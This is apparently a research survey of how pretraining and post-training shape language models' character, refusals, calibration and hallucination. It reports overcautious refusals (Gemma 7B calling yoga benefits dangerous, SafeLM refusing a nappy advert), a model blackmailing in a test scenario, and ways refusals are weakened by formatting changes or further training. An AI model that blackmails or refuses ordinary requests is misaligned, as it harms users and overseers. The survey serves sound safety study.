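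Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of the character it wants, and on stories about AIs that live up to it. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% in a fictional scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone. They report that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. These documents explain a particular character and its reasons, while Tice and colleagues' documents mostly show generic AIs making choices. The later training also differed, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

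Training on documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had trained on beforehand.

Researchers disagree about how early this training has to start. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments reflecting a set of values into about 10% of pretraining documents. They trained one model on the comments throughout and another on the same comments only at the end. On moral dilemmas unlike the training data, the early model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late one when both had 3 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. In a smaller pair of models, the difference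 was about 4 points. Tice and colleagues found little benefit from starting early, perhaps because their questions were closer to their documents.

The advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning data expressed the same persona. Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training can't install values that were absent from pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning of small models is too little evidence for so strong a conclusion, and they leave open whether the link to the persona would hold under reinforcement learning.

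### What the default voice loses

A character trained to give answers people approve of may be a poor guide to what people do. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games, including bargaining over money, haggling over a price and the prisoner's dilemma. Each model received the rules and the history so far, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each possible choice. The better model in each pair was the one whose probabilities correlated more closely with what people did.

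| Setting | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All games over several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models were better at predicting people's decisions once players had a history with each other and could retaliate or return favours, while post-trained models were better at predicting isolated decisions, where people stay closer to textbook answers. In games played once, the post-trained models' predictions were also closer to the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. General damage from post-training would not explain this pattern. Shapira and colleagues think that rewarding approved answers makes models give less probability to behaviour such as bluffing and revenge, which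 people show but rarely endorse.

The comparison has two limitations. The people were playing against language models, but they either weren't told so or knew only that it was possible. The researchers also excluded about half of the possible comparisons in the multi-round games, because a model put too little probability on the allowed choices or both models predicted poorly.

In bargaining and price negotiation, the base model still predicted human decisions better than the post-trained model in 105 of 108 comparisons when both were asked to predict what a human would do, and in 100 of 106 when both were told to act selfishly. The post-trained models may still contain what they need to predict these decisions, but simple instructions to play someone else did not bring it out.

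## Refusing harmful requests

To refuse a request for the right reason, a model has to recognise that the request is harmful and then decline it. It can do one without the other, for example by recognising the harm and helping anyway, or by declining a harmless request because it contains an alarming word. Base models seem fairly good at recognising harm, but they refuse erratically.

### Finding harmfulness in a model's activity

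In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for the difference inside chat models. They subtracted the average hidden state for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones to get a direction, r. Du and colleagues later used the same method.

Cosine similarity then shows how closely the hidden state h of a new prompt lines up with that direction:

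cos(h, r) = (h · r) / (|h| |r|).

The cosine similarity between a prompt's hidden state and r is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation works the same way with two. If the harmful average is (3, 1) and the harmless average is (−1, 1), their difference, r, is (4, 0). A new prompt with the state (2, 1) has a similarity of 0.89, so it looks harmful, while one with the state (−1, 2) has a similarity of −0.45.

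A single direction of this kind controlled refusal in all 13 chat models tested, which had up to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless instructions already produce different activity along this direction in base models. This suggests that the model learns the distinction during pretraining, and that post-training makes it act on that distinction more reliably.

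The separation alone is weak evidence that a base model represents harm itself. The harmful instructions came from collections of dangerous requests and the harmless ones from a general instruction dataset, so the two sets also differ in topic and vocabulary. A direction that responded only to mentions of crime and weapons would separate them too.

### Recognising harm without refusing

It was also unclear whether the direction represented harm or refusal, since chat models nearly always refuse the harmful set and answer the harmless one. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the models' mistakes to tell the two apart. They collected harmful instructions that three chat models had accepted and harmless ones that the models had refused, then compared the hidden states for these instructions with those for instructions the models had handled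 correctly.

At the last token of the instruction, the models' internal states mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to accept a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. A few tokens later, at the end of the chat template, the states grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. When the models made the wrong decision, they had therefore often classified the request correctly first.

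A second experiment tested whether the two signals have different effects. The researchers took harmless instructions such as "how to kill the lights in my room?" and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the right answer is "No". When they shifted the hidden states along the harmfulness direction, the models tended to answer "Certainly", as if the request were harmful. When they shifted the states along the refusal direction, the models still answered "No".

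Zhao and colleagues found that undoing a model's refusals barely changes its internal sign that a request is harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) bases a defence on this distinction between recognising harm and refusing. The defence reinforces the refusal behaviour itself during further training.

### How often base models refuse

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs Refuse Too* that base models also refuse harmful requests, whereas Arditi and colleagues had described refusal as a behaviour that develops only in fine-tuning. Kissane's team gave three base models (Qwen1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) 100 harmful instructions, formatted with user and assistant labels. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a common refusal phrase, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The discussion under their post adds a figure for Pythia 12B, an older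 open model. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, later tested the base version of Olmo-3-7B on different prompts and used a language model to grade the responses.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen1.5, Gemma 2 and LLaMA 1, base (average) | 48% | 3% |
| Their chat versions (average) | 90% | 3% |
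| LLaMA 1 7B, base | about half | not reported |
| Pythia 12B, base | 13% | not reported |
| Olmo-3-7B, base | 56.3% | 5.5% |

The base models refused an average of 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, so they were not refusing at random. Chat training nearly doubled the average refusal rate for harmful requests and left the rate for harmless ones unchanged.

The exact refusal rates are less informative, because base models are so sensitive to the prompt. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the turns "User" and "Assistant", and all of them when it began with a short description of a helpful and polite AI assistant. One reader of the post suggested that a base model would predict far fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". On this view, the model refuses when it predicts that a character would refuse, and the prompt helps determine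 the character.

### Does the habit come from chatbots?

The simplest explanation for these refusals is that the base models' pretraining data included chatbot output. Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals sound like a chatbot's. Readers of the post pointed out that the training data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen1.5, included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. Google had also filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which may have left fewer examples of people complying with harmful requests.

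Olmo's training data are public, so researchers can search them for refusals. Wang and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from the data that contain a paragraph beginning "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". Some of these may be ordinary human apologies. Nobody has retrained Olmo without these documents, so it isn't known whether they cause the model's refusals.

LLaMA 1 is harder to explain this way. Its web text was collected before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, yet the model refused about half of the harmful requests. The reader who had proposed filtering as the main cause withdrew the argument after considering this case.

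LLaMA 1's refusals, however, were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. When Kissane and colleagues strengthened the base model's own refusal direction, the model often claimed not to understand the request or to be unable to help. One of the researchers suspects that these replies come from a very common kind of sentence on the web, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to."

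Counting refusals by their opening phrases includes claims of incompetence, which aren't refusals on grounds of harm. But LLaMA 1 did not make such claims indiscriminately. The three models refused an average of 3% of the harmless requests, so none of them can have refused more than about 10%. Something about the harmful requests made declining more likely, whether the harm itself or just the difficulty of continuing such an unusual prompt.

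The models' internal activity also suggests that older and newer models differ. In Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2, a refusal direction taken from the chat model also controlled refusal in the base model, so chat training apparently strengthened an existing mechanism. This agrees with the later comparison of base and post-trained models, in which the direction transferred well in the small Qwen1.5 and poorly in Llama-3.1. In LLaMA 1, adding the direction produced more refusals, but the base model's existing refusals did not seem to depend on it.

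Ordinary human text therefore seems to be enough to give a base model a crude tendency to refuse harmful requests. Chatbot text probably adds the polished wording and may make refusals more reliable. But LLaMA 1 is weaker than Gemma 2, and its answers were sometimes nonsense, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of chatbot text. Testing talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, against its modern twin would be more informative.

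### How the first words change what the model refuses

If a base model can both refuse and comply, the first few tokens of its response may be enough to determine which it does. Wang and colleagues tested this on the Olmo-3-7B base model with XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones worded to resemble them, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). They prefilled the first few tokens of each response and sampled eight responses per request.

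The researchers compared an apologetic opening, an agreeable one, and one they had already found to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. A separate model, WildGuard, judged whether each response was a refusal and whether it contained harmful content.

| Opening supplied | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Harmful responses to unsafe requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
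| Apology | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |
| Agreeable | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| Reasoning | 81.9% | 4.2% | 0.2% |

The apology made the model refuse almost everything, though this effect is partly automatic because WildGuard counted the supplied words as part of the response. The agreeable opening made the model refuse fewer unsafe requests and more safe ones.

The reasoning opening is the most informative, because the same few tokens led the model to refuse most unsafe requests and very few safe ones. After this opening, the model tended to discuss the request before responding. It planned an explanation for the Python question, and described a request about mass violence as serious and illegal before declining. When it did not refuse an unsafe request, only about 1% of its responses were harmful. Its behaviour moved towards that of Olmo's post-trained versions without any change to the weights,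 so selective refusal was a latent capability of this base model.

The agreeable and reasoning openings contain the same word and differ only in spacing and punctuation, so the meaning of the word can't explain the result. Wang and colleagues compared the model's hidden states with those produced by its training documents. Both openings initially moved the states closer to those from documents containing worked reasoning, but the similarity lasted longer after the reasoning opening. The apology moved them closer to those from documents containing refusals. These comparisons show only correlations, and although the team edited training data to establish the cause of the reasoning effect in mathematics, they did not do the same for refusal.

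The selective effect also seems to be particular to Olmo. In the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, the apology again made refusal more likely, but the opening that worked for Olmo reduced refusals of unsafe requests. On safety prompts, the cues that improved the Qwen models' mathematics acted like an agreeable opening. A developer therefore can't assume, without testing the model, that reasoning before an answer will lead it to judge well which requests to refuse.

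### What post-training has to add

A base model can recognise harm very well and still have no settled policy on what to refuse. Its training text comes from people who disagree about what should be refused, and the same information can be appropriate in one request and harmful in another. For example, a patient and someone planning a poisoning may both ask which drugs are dangerous together. Developers have to decide how much context should matter, which risks justify withholding an answer, and what a refusal should look like, such as whether it gives a reason or offers a safer alternative.

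Post-training also has to make the policy hold across different wordings, conversations and samples. At a 56% refusal rate, many unsafe requests get through, even if the same model can refuse them under another prompt. Full post-training raises the rate, but refusals still depend on how a request is presented. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama-3's refusal rate on one set of harmful instructions fell from 96.0% to 58.9% when only the formatting around them changed. They suspect that whether such models refuse is largely determined while they process the template that follows the instruction.

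Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. Refusal rates on harmful requests can't measure it, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly. Ordinary harmless requests are also too easy a test, so XSTest uses safe requests with threatening vocabulary. In many false refusals, the model may already have the information needed to recognize the request as harmless. Zhao and colleagues found that refused harmless requests still looked harmless in the hidden states at the end of the instruction. Their detector, built on this signal, identified unsafe inputs about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a model fine-tuned for that job. Training to reduce over-refusal could therefore focus on linking the decision to refuse to this existing signal.

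### Putting refusal into pretraining

Some researchers want models to learn refusal before post-training, partly so that ordinary further training is less likely to weaken it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took this approach with SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harm and had a language model rewrite much of the harmful material with explanations and historical context. They turned the worst of it into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. They also presented the same lessons as educational articles.

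A base model may not treat a request as something to answer, so testing it requires a different kind of prompt. Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as unfinished text. A base model with standard pretraining produced harmful output for 44% of these prompts, and SafeLM's base model did so for 11%.

After safety fine-tuning, both kinds of model had attack success near zero. The difference returned when the team trained them further on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety. They used this stage to compare versions of the pretraining data:

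| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics training |
| --- | --- |
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text from the pretraining data did not help on its own. Maini and colleagues think a model trained without such text can't learn how to respond to it. Marking harmful passages with a special tag during pretraining, and steering generation away from text likely to produce the tag, reduced attack success to about 8%.

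Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, give another reason why filtering may fail. They trained small models on invented facts about drugs and their effects. The models were supposed to explain a drug's side effects but refuse to name a drug that would cause a given injury. Even after they removed every statement that named a drug for a given injury, attacks still succeeded 30.6% of the time in one test, because the models could infer the drug from what they had learned about side effects. Removing all mention of injuries nearly eliminated the problem, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from about 73% to 54%.

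Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, keeps most of the text and inserts a short verdict after every passage of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labels each passage safe or unsafe. An unsafe verdict also names the type of harm and is followed by the token that ends a document, so the model learns to stop there. The attack success rate on unfinished harmful text fell from 9.89% to 2.92% for a 1.7-billion-parameter base model. A variant that added a brief hint about how consecutive passages connect lowered it to 1.01%.

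The starting point of 9.89% is far below the 44% that Maini and colleagues reported for a standard model of the same size. The two baseline models were trained on different text, and Li and colleagues used only educational web pages already filtered for quality and safety. The reductions within each study are therefore more meaningful than a comparison between the studies.

A base model that stops after an unsafe verdict does not yet decline requests and explain why, as an assistant can. Li and colleagues found that their method depended heavily on matching post-training. In one test designed to draw unsafe answers from the finished models, 64.2% of responses complied when training included no verdicts. The compliance rate was 65.5% with verdicts only in pretraining, 17.7% with verdicts only in post-training, and 7.5% with both. In this test, verdicts in pretraining helped only when post-training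 also included them.

The studies differ on how much over-refusal these methods cause. Maini and colleagues mention a modest loss of helpfulness in their introduction, but their test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects found no such loss. When Li and colleagues tested SafeLM on 300 ordinary requests, it scored 88.7% for helpfulness, compared with 93.7% for their standard model and 96.0% for the one trained with verdicts. SafeLM refused to write an advertisement for nappies because the product was for children. It also refused to plan a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style, calling the style culturally inappropriate.

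SafeLM also followed about 13% of the instructions on IFEval, roughly half the rate of the other two models. Li and colleagues attribute this to over-refusal, but SafeLM had been fine-tuned on different instruction data, which could explain some of the gap.

The evidence that the verdict method avoids over-refusal is also limited, because it comes from ordinary requests, which seldom look dangerous. In Li and colleagues' test of how well their models classify responses, adding verdicts to pretraining raised the share of unsafe content caught from 80.4% to 91.2%, but it also raised the share of unsafe verdicts that were wrong from about 2% to 5%. A test such as XSTest would show whether these extra errors lead the models to refuse safe requests.

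## How well a base model's probabilities match its accuracy

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model answers 100 questions with 70% confidence in each answer, about 70 should be correct. Pretraining often produces well-calibrated base models, although nobody trains them for it, and post-training usually makes their calibration worse.

A model can be well calibrated and still be wrong most of the time. For example, a model that answers 100 hard questions with 20% confidence in each answer and gets 20 right is perfectly calibrated on those questions. Calibration describes groups of answers, so it can't be used to identify which 20 are right.

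To check calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. In this plot, called a reliability diagram, a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

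Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence and gets 60 right, then gives another 100 with 90% confidence and gets 85 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.075. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that ECE depends on the choice of bins. A model can also get an ECE near zero by giving its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, which doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

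### Where to read a model's confidence

The simplest measure of a base model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the next token. If a prompt contains a multiple-choice question and ends with "Answer:", the probabilities of A, B, C and D give the model's confidence in each option. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different token sequences with the same meaning. Researchers can instead sample many answers and count how many agree, or ask the model to write its confidence as a number in ordinary text.

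Early work focused on token probabilities. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on true-or-false questions and a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Replacing one option with "none of the above" harmed both accuracy and calibration.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested how well a 52-billion-parameter model could judge its own answers to problems in trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics and programming. The model first produced an answer, then received a new prompt that included the answer and asked whether it was true or false. The probability the model assigned to "true", called P(True), was the measure of its confidence. Its judgments improved when the prompt also included several other answers it had sampled.

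OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) compared the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The base model was well calibrated, and the post-trained model had a larger calibration error.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeats the comparison on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam across many subjects, with six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The table averages the paper's ECE figures over the six models.

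| Source of the confidence | Base | Post-trained, with chat template |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.062 | 0.220 |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 |
| Stated level, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.340 | 0.501 |

Post-training raised average accuracy by about 5 percentage points but made the models' confidence less reliable, by an amount that varied widely between models. For the answer letter, the calibration error of the 70-billion-parameter Llama rose from 0.057 to 0.109, and that of the smallest Gemma rose from 0.062 to 0.421.

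The base models' token probabilities were fairly well calibrated, but their stated confidence was poor. A confidence figure the model writes is a prediction of what someone would write there, and it need not match the probabilities inside the network. The test was also severe, because for the last three rows the model had to judge all four options in turn. Three of them were wrong, so a tendency to agree with any proposed answer produces a large error.

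### From wordings to meanings

Multiple-choice tests don't show whether base models are also calibrated when they write answers in their own words. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues tested this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) by sampling 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and grouping them by meaning. For mathematics, a program extracted and compared the final answers. For most other responses, another language model reduced each to a short answer and judged which answers meant the same.

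Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and 35 of the 50 responses mean Canberra, 12 mean Sydney and 3 mean Melbourne. The model's answer is the most common meaning, Canberra, and its confidence is 35/50, or 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues call a model semantically calibrated if, over many questions, its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct.

### Why predicting text produces calibration

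Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the sum of −log p over the tokens that actually came next. The sum has no term for the meaning of a whole answer. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining still produces calibration, because a miscalibrated model could easily lower its loss.

Take a model that is 70% confident on a certain group of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could lower its confidence to 60% on all of them by making every wording of its top answer a little less likely. This would reduce the average loss by

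0.6 · log₂(0.6 / 0.7) + 0.4 · log₂(0.4 / 0.3) ≈ 0.03 bits per question.

The reduction in loss is small, but it comes from a simple rule that applies to every question in the group. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no rule of this kind can reduce its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. This assumption has partial theoretical support, but no proof for real language models.

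The remaining difficulty is that a model can change its answers only one token at a time. To lower the probability of all answers that mean Canberra, it has to adjust each next token according to

new probability ∝ old probability × [1 + (w − 1) · g].

Here w is the factor applied to every Canberra answer, and g is the probability that the response will end up meaning Canberra if this token comes next. Lowering the probability of a Canberra answer from 70% to 60% requires a w of about 0.64. As the first word, "Canberra" has a g of 1, "Sydney" has a g of 0, and "The" has a g of about 0.7, because a response that begins "The capital of Australia is" could still name any city. After rescaling, the probability of "Canberra" as the first word falls by 14%, that of "Sydney" rises by a third, and that of "The" stays the same. The correction to responses that begin with "The" comes when they reach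 the city's name.

To make these adjustments, the network has to estimate how likely it is to give each possible answer, such as Canberra, before it has written anything. It doesn't need the right answer to do this. It could plausibly make such an estimate for a question about a capital city, but not for a long mathematics problem, where it has to work through the steps before it can predict its own result.

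Nakkiran and colleagues tested this requirement. They trained small adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to predict from a question alone how likely the original model was to give each final answer. Each adapter learned from its model's own answers, right or wrong. Where an adapter predicted these probabilities well, the original model was also well calibrated. The worst predictions and the largest calibration errors mostly came from chain-of-thought prompts, in which the model reasons step by step before answering.

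### Three predictions and their tests

The theory predicts that base models will be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or preference training, because these methods do not minimise cross-entropy. It also gives no reason to expect calibration with chain-of-thought reasoning, because the model can't predict its answer in advance. Nakkiran and colleagues checked these predictions in more than 650 tests on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Each prompt included five worked examples and called for a short phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning.

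Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Many of the post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident. The table gives calibration errors, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct, a set of mainly competition-level mathematics problems.

| Model and response style | 4B | 8B | 14B |
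| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base, short phrase | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, full sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, step-by-step reasoning | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained, short phrase | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, full sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, step-by-step reasoning | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error above 0.9 is possible only if a model is almost certain and almost always wrong, so the fourth row probably reflects more than ordinary overconfidence. Qwen models often reasoned even when the prompt asked for a single word, and the team excluded those long responses, so the remaining answers may not be typical.

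Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many individual samples ended in a wrong answer. For example, if 60% of the samples reach the right answer and the rest give various wrong ones, the model's confidence is 60%, even though its most common answer is correct. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct problems.

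Base models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, and base models' accuracy did not correlate with their calibration error. A small model can therefore get most trivia questions wrong and still be calibrated, as long as its samples disagree often enough. Earlier work with multiple-choice questions found that calibration improved with size, so this result may hold only when confidence is measured by agreement among samples.

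The theory also concerns how well a model's probabilities match its training text, rather than the truth. If most documents repeat a misconception, a model lowers its loss by repeating it. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because its correct answers differ from what people usually write.

### What each kind of post-training does

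Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses cross-entropy, so in theory it can preserve calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the Mistral-7B base model and a version trained only with SFT were fairly well calibrated, while a version trained with SFT and then direct preference optimisation (DPO) was clearly miscalibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same contrast for Qwen3-4B trained on identical data with SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. SFT gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The starting model had already been post-trained, so this comparison shows how each method affects an assistant rather than a base model.

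DPO has this effect because it rewards a wider gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. If the training pairs always favour the same answer, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the answer's probability never settles at a level that matches how often it is right. Where developers train with a reward model, its biases can add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense cite earlier work in which reward models favoured confident responses whether or not they were correct.

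Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also rewards certainty, even though it checks whether answers are correct. Suppose a model can only narrow a question down to two answers, and in such cases the likelier one is right 60% of the time. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, sampling with those probabilities earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while always giving the likelier answer earns 0.60. Training therefore pushes the model towards 100% confidence in an answer that is right 60% of the time.

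Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured how confidence and calibration changed as they trained Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model, on mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, a competition exam, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of its calibration error due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They argue that the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one correct response. Spreading the probability over several correct responses would earn the same reward, so the model doesn't have to favor a single response to maximize it.

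More training with the same reward is unlikely to restore calibration. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) measured the probability of the final decision token in 64 responses per question, sampled before RLVR. It concludes that RLVR can only reinforce responses that are already overconfident, because the models produce too few with moderate confidence. Developers can instead add a separate reward for stating confidence accurately, which Ma and colleagues did without losing accuracy.

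Some newer results show a less clear distinction between SFT and the other methods. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Tülu 3, an openly documented model, through its training stages while keeping answer length nearly constant. SFT alone raised the rate of confident errors from 0.28% to 1.16%. In the Mistral and Llama models it studied, DPO and RLVR then multiplied the number of such errors by up to 13.7. The rise from SFT could occur because cross-entropy calibrates a model to its training examples, and SFT examples usually give one definite answer, written by a person or model that may know more than the model being trained. That rise is still small compared with the increase in the later stages.

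### How much of the damage is reversible

Post-training worsens calibration mostly by changing the weights, but the chat format also adds some error. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense found that the average calibration error for the answer letter was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the post-trained models without the chat template, and 0.220 with it.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's message than when it appeared in the user's. The difference averaged 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for stated levels such as "high". Moving the answer into the user's message reduced the average ECE by between 0.10 and 0.26, depending on the measure. They recommend this as a simple correction because it needs no retraining.

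A base model can also be used to correct a post-trained model's confidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used the Gemma-3-12B base model, which had an ECE of 4.4% on medical exam questions, to adjust the confidence of DeepSeek-V3. After the adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 had an ECE of 6.7%. The method doesn't require the correct answers to the questions, so it is useful for new subjects.

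Adjusting token probabilities works only if they still help distinguish reliable answers from unreliable ones. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found that many post-trained models put nearly all their probability on one option whatever the question. Raising the temperature can soften such probabilities, but it can't restore the lost distinction. Mistral's models were an exception. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral had the same problem, while Qwen3 and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 matched or improved on the calibration of base models. The better-calibrated models considered several options in their reasoning, whereas the others settled on one early. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training are the cause, but they had no access to the training recipes.

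The same team collected 685,000 long answers from 12 post-trained models, mostly to science and mathematics questions. Answers averaged 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic set and 2,403 on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Stated confidence and P(True) had little relation to correctness, but agreement among ten sampled answers was closely related to it.

Müller and colleagues present this as an extension of the semantic calibration result to harder problems. It is also in some tension with the original findings, because these were post-trained models reasoning at length, and Nakkiran and colleagues often found poor calibration under those conditions. Their theory allows for calibration in such cases but doesn't explain it.

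The difference may come partly from how calibration was measured. Müller and colleagues mainly report the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be high even when the confidence values are wrong. For example, if every answer with 60% agreement were right and every answer with 40% agreement were wrong, the correlation would be perfect even though the calibration was poor. Their reliability diagrams support good calibration, but they left base models out of this experiment because base models handled long answers poorly, so we can't tell from these results how much post-training changed calibration. Agreement is also a misleading measure of confidence when a model makes the same mistake in every sample.

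The effect of reinforcement learning on calibration depends on when in a response researchers measure confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that a model trained this way was poorly calibrated before it started reasoning, but that its confidence in finished reasoning was the most useful for picking out reliable answers of the methods compared. After SFT, the model was similarly confident in its finished attempts whether they were right or wrong, perhaps because they all imitated the same teacher.

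Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with public weights. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine technical reports and model cards, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none included a calibration result. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training remains a rare public example for a leading commercial model.

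## Saying "I don't know"

Abstaining means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, unlike refusing, which means declining because a request seems harmful. When a base model answers the same question several times, the share of answers that agree tends to match its accuracy, so it already has much of the information it needs to abstain. But it seldom writes "I don't know", and post-trained models often guess too.

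In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement between the dates reveals the model's uncertainty, but each answer on its own looks like a statement of fact.

### Why the uncertainty doesn't reach the text

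A base model predicts what people write, and people who don't know someone's birthday rarely write about it. A sentence that begins "Adam Kalai was born on" nearly always ends with a date. If his birthday wasn't in the training data, the model's best prediction spreads probability over many dates. Sampling then picks one, and the finished sentence doesn't show how low that date's probability was.

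In the training text, "I don't know" refers to what the writer didn't know. A forum user may not know the capital of Australia, which the model can name, while an obituary writer knows a date the model hasn't been trained on. To predict these words well, the model has to estimate what the writer knows. No training document describes the gaps in the model's own knowledge, because every document was written before the model existed.

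### From judging statements to making them

Kalai and colleagues formalize this by comparing two tasks, generating true statements and classifying a given statement as true or false. They prove that a calibrated model that classifies badly must also generate errors.

The judging test consists half of true statements from the training text and half of false ones, picked evenly from all plausible errors. Let |E| be the number of plausible errors and |V| the number of valid statements. Any language model can take the test if we count a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

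generation error rate ≥ 2 × (share misjudged) − |V| / |E| − δ.

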